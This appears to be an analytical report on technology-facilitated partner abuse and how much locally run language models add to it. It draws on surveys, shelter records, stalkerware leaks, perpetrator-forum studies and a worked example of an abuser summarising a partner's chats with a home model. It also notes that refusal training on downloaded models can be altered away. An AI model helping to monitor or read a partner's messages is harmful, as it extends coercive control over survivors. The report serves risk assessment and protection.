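# Local language models and technology abuse by intimate partners

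## Partner abuse through technology, and models that run at home

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of digital devices, accounts or services to monitor, harass, impersonate or control someone. It is a form of domestic abuse when the target is a current or former partner, and it seldom requires much technical skill. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 types of abuse and 28 means of committing it, drawn from earlier research. The types include tracking, live audio or video surveillance, impersonation, financial abuse and account takeover, which means signing in to someone's accounts, or locking them out, without their free consent. The means include stalkerware (an app that secretly sends a phone's messages, location or other data to another person) and dual-use apps, which have a legitimate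 purpose such as finding a lost phone. They also include things people don't usually think of as tools, such as a shared phone plan or the answer to an account-recovery question.

Many of these acts look minor one at a time. Someone who checks a partner's location once may only be wondering when to start dinner. In coercive control, a lasting pattern of surveillance, isolation, threats and rules by which one partner dominates the other, the same check helps maintain that dominance. Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, observe that privacy invasion often accompanies and extends power that one person already holds over another. A new tool can therefore do harm without making any single act worse, perhaps just by letting the abuser keep the act up every day.

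The newer tool is the large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies offer the strongest models over the internet, and since 2023 developers have also released models that people can download and run on their own machines. How much these downloadable models change for a survivor, a person who is or has been the target of partner abuse, depends first on how much a partner can do without AI.

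### The partner as attacker

Security engineers usually plan for strangers. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security that together covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. Protections designed against strangers rely on assumptions about where the attacker is, what he knows, whether he can pressure the owner and how soon he will give up, and all of these assumptions fail when the attacker is a partner.

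A partner who lives in the same home can see the phone's screen, watch its owner enter the PIN and pick it up when the owner leaves the room. Two-factor authentication, which requires a one-time code as well as a password, protects much less in a shared home because the code may appear on the phone's locked screen. Couples also choose to share computers, backup systems and streaming accounts. Whoever pays for a family phone plan may be able to access the data for every line on it. Some survivors have told researchers that after they secured their own devices, the abuser kept monitoring them through their child's device.

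An abusive partner also knows the answers to questions used to check identity, which a stranger would struggle with. Some banks ask for earlier addresses, and security questions tend to be about a first pet, a favourite teacher or a mother's maiden name. One of Facebook's backup checks required users to identify people in photographs. The partner still knows these answers after the couple separate. In an Australian case that Levy and Schneier describe, a man stalked his former girlfriend with the help of an app connected to her car. He had the registration details because he had helped her buy it.

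A partner who does not know enough to get access can use force or threats to make a survivor hand over a password, leave her phone unlocked or keep location sharing on. A website cannot distinguish a willing sign-in from one made in fear. He may also know about her immigration status or health, hold intimate photographs, or control the money, any of which he can use against her if she objects. Cutting off his access can therefore be the wrong response even when it is technically correct. Advocates sometimes advise survivors not to do so straight away, because he may turn to other kinds of violence. Safety planning means working out with her how he may react before anyone changes a device, an account or a living arrangement.

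The last assumption is that an attacker weighs the effort against the reward. A burglar does, but someone driven by jealousy or a wish for control does not. Schneier recalls that, as a child, he opened a four-digit padlock at home by trying the combinations one after another. The 10,000 combinations would probably have kept out a burglar, but he had nothing else to do that day.

None of this needs programming, and Levy and Schneier describe privacy invasions between intimates as technically simple and socially complicated. Any claim about AI's effect on this abuse therefore has to account for how much abusers can already do without it. A model that can find flaws in software is a serious matter for a bank, but it offers little to a man who already has his partner's password. If models matter in partner abuse, they are more likely to matter for the parts that consist of reading and writing.

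### Hosted, open-weight and local models

A hosted model runs on a company's servers. People use it through a website or an app, and the company can log use, refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can download, run and alter. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code. Few developers do. Of sixteen notable open releases reviewed for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the full recipe for its data. The weights are enough to run a model and change it, so the distinction matters little here.

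A local model is an open-weight model running on the user's own computer or phone, where its developer can't see how it is used. But many people use open-weight models through a company, as they would use ChatGPT. Mozilla found, for example, that in August 2026 eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights.

When the model runs on the abuser's own machine, five things disappear:

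- The account. There is no sign-up, and so no email address, phone number or payment card that ties a person to what he asked for.
- The logs. Requests and answers stay on his computer, where no company can look through them for signs of abuse.
- Refusals that the company can enforce. A refusal is a model's declining to do what it was asked. Developers train models to decline some harmful requests, and a downloaded copy starts out with that training, but the developer cannot stop anyone from altering the copy. Nor can it tighten the copy later or put a separate filter in front of it. (How often models decline requests of this kind to begin with is another matter.)
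- Suspension. A company can close the account of someone who misuses its service. It cannot recall a file.
- Records that a court can demand. A company that hosts a model may hold dated requests under a customer's name, and a court can order it to produce them. With a local model, any record is on the user's own machine.

Running a language model locally conceals an abuser's preparation, but much of the other evidence remains. A threatening message drafted on a home computer still reaches the survivor over a phone network or a messaging service, and those companies have records. Signing in to someone else's account can leave a trace with the account's provider. Police can also seize a computer and examine it.

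How much a survivor loses from this depends on how well companies were using their controls, and the record is mixed. In January 2026 it emerged that people were using Grok, xAI's assistant, to produce sexualised images of women and minors from simple prompts. After criticism, xAI limited the feature. Lisa Sugiura, a professor of cybercrime and gender at the University of Portsmouth, and her co-author Jason Nurse point out that the limits appear to cover only some jurisdictions and some users, and that companies tend to add safety measures after public pressure. The control was late and partial, but xAI could apply it to a great many people at once, which no one can do with copies of a model already on people's hard drives.

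### What a home computer can run in late 2026

The lag behind the best hosted models can be measured for the best open-weight models of any size or for the best that fit on a home machine. The second lag matters more for what an abuser could run at home.

The best open-weight models trail proprietary ones by a few months in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the leading hosted model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found a similar lag, averaging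 four months since January 2026. The lag is longer on cyber tasks, at six to seven months in October 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

But the leading open-weight models are very large. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, gives the size of two strong ones as 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Even after the compression that hobbyists commonly use, the smaller one would take up more than 450 gigabytes, while a good gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory.

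In August 2025, Epoch AI made the most careful estimate of how far home models lag behind the best models of any kind. Models that fit on a single top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that the practical lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

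More recent evidence fits that range, though it is thinner. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran it offline on a high-end laptop from a 17-gigabyte file. *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page by Artificial Analysis, gives it 52 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The median for open-weight models of similar size is 9. The score equals that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model, and is one point below the two very large models that Willison discussed. On Epoch AI's index the model reportedly scored 153, against 152 for Claude Opus 4.5, a strong hosted model from November 2025. That would put it just under nine months behind at release. The comparison comes from a forum user and is reported in *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026),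 an article on Local Model Watch, a Japanese site about home-run models, which labels it unconfirmed. By December 2026 Opus 4.5 was a year old, so by Raschka's way of counting the lag has grown to about twelve months, unless a newer home-size model has overtaken Qwen 3.8 27B.

Measuring the gap between local and hosted models in months can understate it, because hosted models have been improving quickly. In Mozilla's September 2026 figures, the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 index points below the overall leader, and the best that runs on one server scored 10 points below.

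People who use these models every day are also less impressed than the scores would suggest. Local Model Watch relays complaints that Qwen 3.8 27B gets stuck in loops of second thoughts, that it is comparable to Anthropic's small models rather than its large ones, and that it is far behind on specialised engineering. In June, Ellis (2026) wrote about the previous generation in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. The professional graphics card he bought for his software company paid for itself within two or three months. He still would not trust the model unsupervised, because it got stuck in endless loops and invented facts, and both problems were worse when it was compressed to fit a consumer card. The model can also be slow: Willison waited 21 minutes for one drawing at the default setting. A faster setting took a little over two minutes but gave a poorer drawing.

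These complaints come mostly from programmers with demanding work, and they matter less here. Writing an abusive message or summarising a long conversation between two people is much easier for a model than designing a radio system. A home computer in late 2026 can run a model close to the best chatbot of late 2025. It is slower and makes more errors, but it is capable at ordinary prose. The hardware is probably the larger obstacle for now. Most households do not own a top gaming card, and an abuser who is content with a hosted chatbot has no reason to buy one unless the chatbot refuses his requests or he worries about leaving a record.

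### The limiting factor and the added risk

A local model makes a given kind of abuse easier if it removes or loosens the limiting factor, which is whatever currently holds the abuser back. This may be access, skill, time or the risk of being identified. Even a very capable model changes little if it helps only with something that was never an obstacle.

How much a local model helps an abuser depends on the obstacle. It will usually be no use where the obstacle is physical access to a phone. It can substitute for some skills, such as writing fluently in a language the abuser barely knows, and it can save time on work that involves reading or writing a lot of text. It has only a limited effect on whether the abuser can be identified, because running the model locally removes the AI company's records but not those of the phone company or the messaging service.

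The risk a language model adds is the harm it makes possible beyond what abusers can already do with other tools. If a tracker already reports someone's location, a model that can guess it from photographs adds little while the tracker works. If a hosted chatbot would do the same task without refusing, running a model at home accounts for little of the added risk, and taking every open-weight model off the internet would not remove it.

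### Example: reading a partner's messages

A man and a woman share a laptop. She signed in to her messaging account on it some months ago and never signed out, so the account is still open when he sits down. He wants to know what she has been saying to her sister.

He could get to her messages because he lives with her, and he needed no skill or software to do it. If she had signed out, a language model would not have signed him back in. He would have had to find or guess her password, or frighten her into giving it up, and partners did all of these things before language models existed.

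If there are 8,500 messages averaging fifteen words each, they come to roughly 127,000 words, which an abuser would need nearly nine hours to read at an ordinary speed. This is also about as much text as Qwen 3.8 27B can take in at once. Artificial Analysis gives its limit as 256,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text, or some 384 printed pages. The model may be slow, but he does not have to watch it. For this half of the tactic, then, a local model does reduce the time he must spend, which is the limiting factor.

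He can already use a search box to look for a name or a word. The added risk is that a summary could reveal something he cannot easily search for because his partner and her sister never put it in plain terms, such as whether she is thinking of leaving. A hosted model of similar ability could produce the same summary, but when the model runs at home, no company can decline the request or notice that he makes it every week.

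The change may not be large, because a patient man will read all 8,500 messages himself. The model matters more for someone who would otherwise have given up after skimming for ten minutes, or who could spend one long evening reading but not one every week. A home model's mistakes don't protect his partner, since he may act on a made-up affair or a misinterpreted joke as readily as on something true.

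The two halves also need different protections. A refusal by the model could stop only the reading, and he may be able to get around it on his own machine. Signing the laptop out of her account stops both halves, whatever software he has, as long as he cannot get back in. He will probably notice, so signing out belongs in a safety plan before she does it.

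## Surveys and clinic records of what abusers do

The man with the shared laptop got to his partner's messages through her account. German domestic abuse services hear about this kind of access more often than any other use of technology. Their records, along with interviews and national surveys, are the baseline for judging what a local model adds. The published figures range from under 1% of women to "almost every survivor", mostly because they cover different people and acts.

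### A catalogue of tactics

Prakash and colleagues drew their list of types and means of abuse partly from interviews with survivors and from analyses of forums where perpetrators talk to one another. The printed list has 18 types and 29 means, one more of each than the totals they state. They sort the types into four groups:

- Data and identity: reading someone's personal data without consent, getting into her accounts or locking her out, deleting her data, exposing private information, and impersonating her.
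- Control of devices and accounts: taking over a device, destroying it, or shutting her out of smart-home equipment.
- Surveillance: monitoring, tracking, and live audio or video.
- Harassment: abusive messages and posts, unwanted contact, financial abuse, psychological abuse such as cutting her off from friends, and disturbance through smart-home devices.

The means of abuse include nine surveillance tools, among them GPS trackers, hidden cameras and stalkerware. Abusers also use fingerprints, dating apps, shared cloud storage and the home router.

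The list has no entry for AI. A language model would be another means of abuse rather than a new type, and it would fit best with monitoring, harassment and impersonation. The list does not show how often each means is used. Surveillance tools make up almost a third of the means listed, yet services seldom hear about some of them.

### Signing in is far more common than spyware

The most detailed recent figures on individual methods come from Ein Team gegen digitale Gewalt ("A Team Against Digital Violence"), a German group that advises women's shelters and counselling centres. In late November 2026 it published a survey of 175 professionals at such services, who estimated how many of their consultations in the previous four weeks had involved technology and which methods had come up. Technology played a part in 51% of the consultations, according to *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner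 greift auch mit Technik an* (Schwarzbeck, 2026). *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), an article by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, explains that the figures for each method are mentions per 100 consultations involving technology. The last column below multiplies them by 0.51 to give a rough figure per 100 consultations of any kind.

| Method | Mentions per 100 consultations involving technology | Mentions per 100 consultations of any kind |
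|---|---|---|
| Signing in to accounts or using devices directly, all forms together | 91.2 | 46.5 |
| Linking the survivor's messaging app to the abuser's computer (part of the 91.2) | 24.3 | 12.4 |
| Bluetooth trackers | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Smart-home devices | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Stalkerware | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal let people use the same account on a phone and a computer. An abuser who links his own computer to the survivor's account can read the survivor's chats, and the link runs in the background without drawing much attention. Social media accounts were the next most often mentioned, more than 15 times, followed closely by Google, Apple and email accounts. A Google or Apple account can expose photos, contacts, saved passwords and browsing history as well as email.

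The 91.2 counts mentions per 100 women, not the percentage of women affected. A woman whose partner reads her chats on his computer, signs in to her email and picks up her phone adds three mentions. If every affected woman had described three such methods, about 30 women in every 100 would account for the whole figure. Schwarzbeck treats it as a share and writes that 90% of cases involved this kind of access, which cannot be concluded from these counts. Counts for single methods are closer to shares, because one case would normally add only one mention to each. Probably about a quarter of the consultations involving technology concerned a linked messaging app.

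Schwarzbeck reports that more than one consultation in five dealt with location monitoring, mostly with objects such as Apple's AirTags, but Bluetooth trackers account for less than a third of those consultations. The rest presumably includes GPS trackers and the other methods Schwarzbeck lists: car location services, parental controls on phones and stalking apps.

These figures are all estimates from memory by people who did not experience the abuse. Professionals interested or trained in the subject may have been more likely to take part, which would push the figures up. The researchers still think the figures are more likely too low, because some professionals don't recognise technical methods and some survivors are too ashamed to mention them. They also have a stake in the matter, since they recommend attaching technical advice centres to domestic abuse services and have run Berlin's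 since the start of 2026. The survey also covers abuse by relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues, not only partners.

One of these biases affects the gap between account access and stalkerware. Professionals surely miss more stalkerware, because it is hidden, while a linked computer appears in the messaging app's settings, where anyone can see it. But even if they had missed four of every five stalkerware cases, the true figure would be 14 mentions per 100, still well below the 24.3 for linked messaging apps alone.

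Interviews show a similar pattern. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed et al., 2018) drew on 89 participants, some of them survivors and others professionals who support them. It describes many of the attacks as technically unsophisticated. The typical abuser is a "UI-bound adversary", someone who is properly signed in and does harm through the ordinary screens and menus of a device or account. Others had downloaded a ready-made spying app. These interviews explain how a tactic works and how it affects the person targeted, but they can't establish how common it is, because participants are usually already in touch with services.

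Access is easy partly because the couple are usually still together. Leitgöb-Guzy and Bieber (2026), in *Ergebnisse der Dunkelfeldstudie „Lebenssituation, Sicherheit und Belastung im Alltag (LeSuBiA)“ I*, present a German government survey that asked about controlling behaviour by partners, such as insisting on knowing where someone is. Among women who had experienced it in the previous five years, 57.1% named a man or woman they had since left but were with at the time, and 33.0% named their current partner. Only 11.5% named someone they had already separated from. (Respondents could give more than one answer.)

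In the abuse that services hear about most, the abuser is often like the man with the shared laptop, who already had access and lacked only the time to read.

Schwarzbeck reports that almost half of the consultations also involved online insults, blackmail with intimate images, unwanted sexual pictures, or profiles and orders the abuser had created in the survivor's name. Some of this abuse consists mostly of writing, but the survey contains no evidence that abusers lacked the skill to do it.

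### How many people it happens to

A survey of professionals cannot show how many people in a country experience this abuse, because it covers only those who sought help. For that, researchers have to ask a sample of the whole population. The survey that Leitgöb-Guzy and Bieber analyse did so with 15,479 people across Germany between July 2023 and January 2025. It measured digital violence in two ways:

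- In the narrow sense, it covers acts that are possible only with digital technology, such as faking a profile, manipulating images or misusing smart-home devices.
- In the wide sense, it also covers emotional abuse, threats, sexual harassment without physical contact, and stalking, if the person said that some of it had happened digitally.

In the wide sense, 5.6% of women and 3.9% of men had experienced digital violence from a current or former partner in the previous five years. In the narrow sense, 0.7% of women and 0.4% of men had. Most digital violence by partners in this survey was therefore familiar abuse carried out by phone or computer. Emotional abuse or threats with a digital element had affected 4.6% of women, and digital stalking had affected 1.0%.

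Public discussion often uses much larger numbers. bvvp's *Faktendossier zu häuslicher Gewalt* (2026), a fact sheet on domestic violence from a German psychotherapists' association, reports that 20.0% of women and 13.9% of men experienced digital violence in the same period. Bitkom's *Ein Viertel der Deutschen hat digitale Gewalt erlebt*, from the German digital industry association, reports a lifetime figure of 25%, based on a telephone poll of 1,004 people in April 2026. Both sources' figures include digital violence by anyone, including strangers, so neither measures partner abuse.

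The 5.6%, on the other hand, is probably too low. Interviewers asked whether emotional abuse, threats, harassment and stalking had taken place digitally, but they did not ask this about controlling behaviour, which is the behaviour that a shared location or an open account helps most with. In the previous five years, 6.2% of women and 7.5% of men had had a partner who insisted on knowing where they were. If the partner checked by phone, the survey counted this as digital violence only if the person also reported it under another heading.

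The *EU gender-based violence survey* (2026), by the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA) and its institute for gender equality (EIGE), rests on more than 100,000 interviews in all 27 member states. Interviewers asked directly about location, and FRA reports that 10.2% of women had had theirs monitored or tracked by an intimate partner. That is nearly twice the German figure for all digital violence by a partner combined. The two surveys differ in countries, periods and questions, so the gap does not measure how much the German survey missed, but much of it probably comes from the questions.

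Prevalence is also a weak measure for the question of AI because it counts a person once whether the abuse happened one time or every day. BIG Berlin, an organisation that works against domestic violence, objects in its *Fachliche Einordnung der LeSuBiA-Studie* to the German survey's headline that women and men experience partner violence about equally often. It argues that prevalence alone leaves out how severe the violence is, its consequences and whether it forms part of a pattern of power and control.

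The survey's data on controlling behaviour support this. More men than women had experienced it in the previous five years (8.7% against 7.1%), but women had experienced more incidents, 948 per 1,000 women against 679 per 1,000 men. Women also rated their fear higher, at 3.4 on a scale of one to seven, against 2.1 for men. Stalking is often persistent too. Among women who had been stalked by anyone, about 44% experienced it at least once a week, and 35.6% had experienced it for more than a year.

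If a local model mainly lets abusers repeat an act more often, prevalence figures will not change. The increase would appear in incident counts, which surveys publish less prominently.

### Whether it is increasing

Referrals to the technology-facilitated and economic abuse team at Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, are rising quickly. The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns* reports 829 referrals in 2025, up 62% from 512 in 2024. Today's Family Lawyer's *Refuge data reveals 78% rise in tech and economic abuse referrals* reports 967 in the year to March 2026, up from 542.

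These two increases cover periods that overlap by nine months, so the second adds little evidence for the first. Together they show that the rise sped up. Subtracting the total for 2025 from the total for the year to March 2026 shows that the team received 138 more referrals in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. The same calculation for a year earlier shows an increase of only 30 between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025.

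Part of the increase in referrals has nothing to do with phones, because the team also handles economic abuse. In the latest year, 43% of the people referred (about 416) reported it, up from 37% (about 200) the year before. That accounts for about half of the total increase. Refuge describes cases in which perpetrators exploited car finance agreements and left survivors in debt. Referrals without reported economic abuse still rose by about 61%, from roughly 342 to 551.

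A referral happens when someone recognises the abuse and knows where to send the survivor. The increase in referrals could come from more abuse, better training for the people who refer, or a better-known service, and probably comes from some of each. The growth also began well before people could run capable models at home. Refuge set up the service in 2017, and referrals in the first half of 2024 were already 92% higher than in the first half of 2019. Any estimate of AI's effect on referrals has to account for this steep earlier growth.

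### What goes uncounted

Estimates of how much domestic abuse involves technology vary widely depending on who is counting. Schwarzbeck reports that German police put the internet's share of partner violence cases at about 13%, and contrasts this with the 51% from shelters and counselling centres. In Forensic Focus' *Emma Pickering, Head Of Technology-Facilitated Abuse And Economic Empowerment, Refuge*, Pickering says that almost every survivor the charity supports has experienced some form of technology abuse. Prakash and colleagues cite studies in which more than 85% of American practitioners had worked with clients who experienced it, but a practitioner with only one such client in a whole career would be included.

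Police learn of the fewest cases. Leitgöb-Guzy and Bieber found that women reported 2.4% of incidents of digital violence in the narrow sense to the police, and men 0.9%. For controlling behaviour by a partner, the rate was 1.1% for both. Even if a woman reported her husband for picking up her phone from the kitchen table, police might not record it as an internet offence, because it is not obviously one.

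Survivors can only report what they know about. *Lessons from the Frontline*, published by the NO MORE campaign against domestic and sexual violence, warns that many may struggle to identify technology abuse. A woman whose ex-partner knows where she has been may suspect a friend of telling him, or blame herself for mentioning it. If she never finds the tracker or the linked computer, she will honestly tell an interviewer that nobody is monitoring her. Every survey of victims, even the largest, misses abuse that victims haven't detected.

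Professionals can spot some of what survivors miss, but most are not technicians. Frauenhauskoordinierung's *Digitale (Ex-)Partnerschaftsgewalt in Frauenhäusern* (2025), an information sheet from an association that coordinates German women's shelters, notes that most shelter staff trained in education or social care and may need outside technical help. It reports that perpetrators increasingly threaten, locate or monitor women already in shelters, sometimes through devices they gave to the couple's children. The sheet gives no figures for this. Locating one woman can reveal a shelter's secret address to a man who may be dangerous to everyone living there.

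People who use services for survivors are also a selected group. Those who reach a shelter have often experienced severe abuse, so tactics may be more frequent and more varied among them than in the population. A partner who controls every call and journey may also keep a survivor from getting there. Records of help-seekers are good evidence of which methods exist and roughly how they rank, and the comparison between signing in and stalkerware uses them for this purpose, but they are poor evidence of how many households are affected.

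### Where AI appears in the records

Family Law's *Emerging domestic abuse risks linked to wearable technology* (2026) reports a February 2026 warning from Refuge of a significant rise in cases in which perpetrators used wearable technology and artificial intelligence to stalk, monitor and control survivors. The 62% increase cited with the warning covers all referrals to the team, so it doesn't show how many cases involved AI or separate AI models from smartwatches. Caseworkers are well placed to notice new tactics early, so the warning is worth taking seriously as a sign of this kind of abuse, though it doesn't show the scale. Refuge also covered AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, in a webinar series on how abusers use digital tools.

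The German government survey counts deepfakes as a form of digital violence in the narrow sense. It defines them as images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered so that they falsely appear genuine. In the survey, 0.7% of women had experienced some form of digital violence in the narrow sense from a partner, so at most 0.7% knew of a deepfake made by a partner. But the interviews ended in January 2025 and asked about the previous five years, so the figure mostly describes a time before good image generators and chatbots run on home computers were widespread. It is useful mainly as a baseline if the government repeats the survey.

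A survivor may come across a deepfake, but it is much harder for her to detect that an abuser used a model to help him read or write. A threatening message looks the same to her whether or not a model drafted it. If a partner uses a local model to summarise her chats, she might find his computer in her list of linked devices, but she couldn't tell from her phone what he did with the messages afterwards. Asking survivors whether an abuser used AI will therefore miss most of this use, however large the sample. Better evidence would have to come from the abuser's computer, his account with an AI company or his own admission.

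## Perpetrator forums and the trade in monitoring apps

Abusers sometimes describe what they do, in online forums about unfaithful partners and in programmes that try to change their behaviour. Companies that sell monitoring apps have also leaked records of their customers and of the people those customers watched. The forum posts and interviews in the main studies predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they are a useful record of what held abusers back without AI.

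### How monitoring apps work

To use stalkerware, someone with access to the survivor's phone installs an app on it. The app copies data from the phone to the seller's server, and the buyer signs in to a web page to view it. Malwarebytes' *Catwatchful “child monitoring” app exposes victims’ data* describes an app that uploaded photos, messages and live location, and let the buyer listen through the phone's microphone and look through its cameras. The seller promised that nobody could detect it.

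The seller does the difficult technical work, and sometimes the buyer may not need to install anything. A breach at another seller, SpyX, exposed about 17,000 Apple Account usernames and passwords, according to BeyondMachines' *Stalkerware SpyX data breach exposed 2 million people*. A service that has someone's Apple login can copy whatever the account stores online, so the buyer is paying for a more convenient kind of account takeover.

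Dual-use apps are harder to police because their code is the same whether the use is harmless or abusive. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of Android's defences against stalkerware, lists them among the things that make studying stalkerware different from studying other malware. The two uses differ in who installed the app and whether the phone's owner agreed, which neither an app store nor a virus scanner can check. *The Web of Abuse* (Almansoori, Islam and colleagues, 2024) mentions an anti-theft app that turns a phone's location back on after someone has switched it off. That is sensible if a thief has the phone, but if the owner switched it off because her partner was following her, the app lets him keep tracking her.

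App stores can ban sellers from advertising apps for spying on a wife, and this seems to have worked. Almansoori and colleagues, summarising their earlier survey of Android app stores, write that apps no longer openly promote partner abuse. But they still found thousands of apps that an abuser could easily use for that purpose.

In *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks*, Roundy, Mendelberg and colleagues (2020) found apps for harassment, impersonation, fraud and concealment as well as surveillance. An abuser could therefore find software to help him pose as someone else before capable language models existed, which lowers the risk that a model adds.

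### What an abuser finds by searching

In 2018 Chatterjee and colleagues tested how easily an abuser could find spying tools. They started with searches he might type, collected the search engine's suggested searches, and repeated the process with those. According to Almansoori and colleagues, ordinary Google searches led Chatterjee's team to thousands of these tools. Some products sold for detecting spyware could also be used to spy.

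For *The Web of Abuse*, researchers collected the first page of Google results for 3,831 searches that an abuser might make and 2,542 that a survivor might make. They read randomly chosen pages until they had 100 relevant ones for each group. They scored these pages on how easy they were to understand and how clearly they told the reader what to do, using a tool designed for judging patient leaflets.

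| | Abuser's searches | Survivor's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read to find 100 relevant ones | 200 | 143 |
| Relevant pages that explicitly discuss surveillance by a partner | 55 | 17 |
| Average score for ease of understanding (out of 100) | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Average score for clear actions (out of 100) | 66.7 | 55.8 |

The survivor's searches were more likely to lead to something relevant, but most of it was general advice about privacy, hackers or hidden cameras in hotels. The abuser's pages were easier to follow. Of these 100 pages, 43 promoted stalkerware and 35 suggested dual-use apps, although only two of the thousands of searches had mentioned spyware by name. Someone who asks only how to see where his wife is may therefore be directed to a seller of monitoring apps.

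A third of the abuser's pages carried a warning that spying on an adult without consent may be illegal. On 15 of them, mostly on sites that sell the apps, the warning was in small or faint print. Only two pages, both on the question-and-answer site Quora, had a stern warning.

One researcher scored all the pages and a second checked only ten, so the exact scores are less reliable than the direction of the gap. The researchers also wrote the first searches themselves, so the study shows what an abuser could find, not what abusers read. Support services mostly hear about direct account access, but only two of the 100 pages suggested using the partner's cloud services, and only two suggested using a shared phone plan.

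Commercial interest probably explains much of this difference, since companies earn money when a man buys a monitoring app but not when he picks up an unlocked phone. The Next Web's *Domestic abusers are using easily accessible apps to stalk* reports that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied the marketing of stalkerware in 2019 and found many companies promoting it for stalking. Counting web pages would therefore greatly overstate how much abuse depends on special software.

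### What abusers tell each other

In 2020 Tseng and colleagues published the first measurement of forums where people discuss how to monitor a partner. They identified five forums, three of them for people investigating infidelity, and classified the strategies that users described and recommended. A companion study, *So-called privacy breeds evil*, examined 556 stories of surveillance posted on infidelity forums. Some posters boasted, some advised others on how to avoid detection, and some asked what to do next.

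The stories followed common patterns, with similar justifications and outcomes. The researchers used them to describe four stages in how a potential perpetrator's approach changes, hoping to identify moments when someone could safely step in. Posters used the forums to seek approval as well as to learn techniques, and they told their stories in a way that made the surveillance seem legitimate. The pages in *The Web of Abuse* mostly offered the same justification, that the reader needed evidence of cheating.

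These forums attract people who suspect an affair and like to write about it, so they overrepresent surveillance. Bellini (2024), in *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse*, used a different source: seven studies, conducted between 2018 and 2021, of programmes for people who have abused a partner. The 152 participants, in Britain and the United States, described what they had done in front of trained staff and often other abusers. Bellini counted the tactics they admitted:

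- sending offensive, hurtful or threatening messages (56)
- destroying a device (43)
- monitoring, often through home security systems (27)
- sharing intimate images (2)
- exposing private information (2)
- impersonation (1)

The two most common forms of attack take no technical skill, and a language model has no role in the second. Bellini found no new forms of attack.

The bottom of the list is less reliable. Participants admitted most readily to what other abusers in the group regarded as acceptable, and were always embarrassed to admit to sharing images, exposing information or impersonation. Those three are probably more common than five admissions suggest. Participants also minimised what they had done. One said he had destroyed his partner's laptop once, then admitted in a later session to destroying several. Participants described themselves as targets of technology abuse far more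 often than as perpetrators.

They also sometimes exaggerated their skill. One boasted that he could steer "the direction of the Wi-Fi waves" at home to switch his partner's devices on and off. He may have wanted to impress the group or frighten her, or he may have believed it.

### What leaks show about buyers and the people they watch

Stalkerware sends everything to the seller, so a single mistake by the seller can expose thousands of people. In February 2026 a hacker published about 536,000 customer records from Struktura, a Ukrainian company said to be behind several phone-tracking services. *Stalkerware Data Breach* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the records included email addresses, parts of payment card numbers and the product each customer had bought, and that the hacker got them through a "trivial" bug in the company's website.

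Earlier leaks were larger. Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025) reports that a flaw in three related apps exposed about 3.2 million customer email addresses, along with the messages, photos and locations of the people being monitored. By May 2025 the company behind the apps had taken them offline without explanation. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have leaked, lists 2.4 million addresses from another seller in *mSpy (2024) Data Breach* (2024) and 2 million in *SpyX Data Breach* (2025).

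Including Catwatchful's roughly 62,000, these leaks total about 8.2 million records. The number of abusers among them must be smaller, since one person may appear in several leaks or have bought an app to watch a child. Many may have signed up without using the app. But the market is clearly large, even though stalkerware makes up a small share of the cases that services see. The records come from many countries and probably several years, whereas the German survey covered four weeks.

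The leaks also show how little protection the sellers give their customers or the people being monitored. The SpyX breach happened in June 2024 and became public in March 2025, and BeyondMachines found no indication that the company had told either group. A survivor whose messages were leaked would probably not have learned that they had been exposed, first to her partner and then to strangers.

Buying a monitoring app creates a record that ties the buyer to it, much as an account with an AI company ties a user to his requests. It is hard to tell whether this deters anyone. The Struktura records had no payment dates (TechRadar, *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists*), so they can't show whether customers kept buying after the earlier leaks. Even sellers have faced little risk of prosecution. *Stalkerware Vendor's Guilty Plea* (Lee, 2026) describes an American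 vendor's plea as a rare win for the government.

### What holds abusers back

Participants in Bellini's study often reported making threats to kill when a relationship was ending or after the survivor had moved out. Bellini suggests this was probably because they could no longer reach her devices. These men continued the abuse after losing access, but switched from handling her devices to sending messages. If a language model helps abusers with messages at all, it may help them most after a separation.

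The Catwatchful leak gives a rough idea of how often customers fail to get access to a phone. It contained data from 26,000 phones and the details of more than 62,000 customers, so even if each phone was linked to a different customer, nearly six customers in ten had no phone in the database. Some presumably never got hold of the partner's phone, or lost their nerve. Others may have signed up out of curiosity, or the company may have deleted old data.

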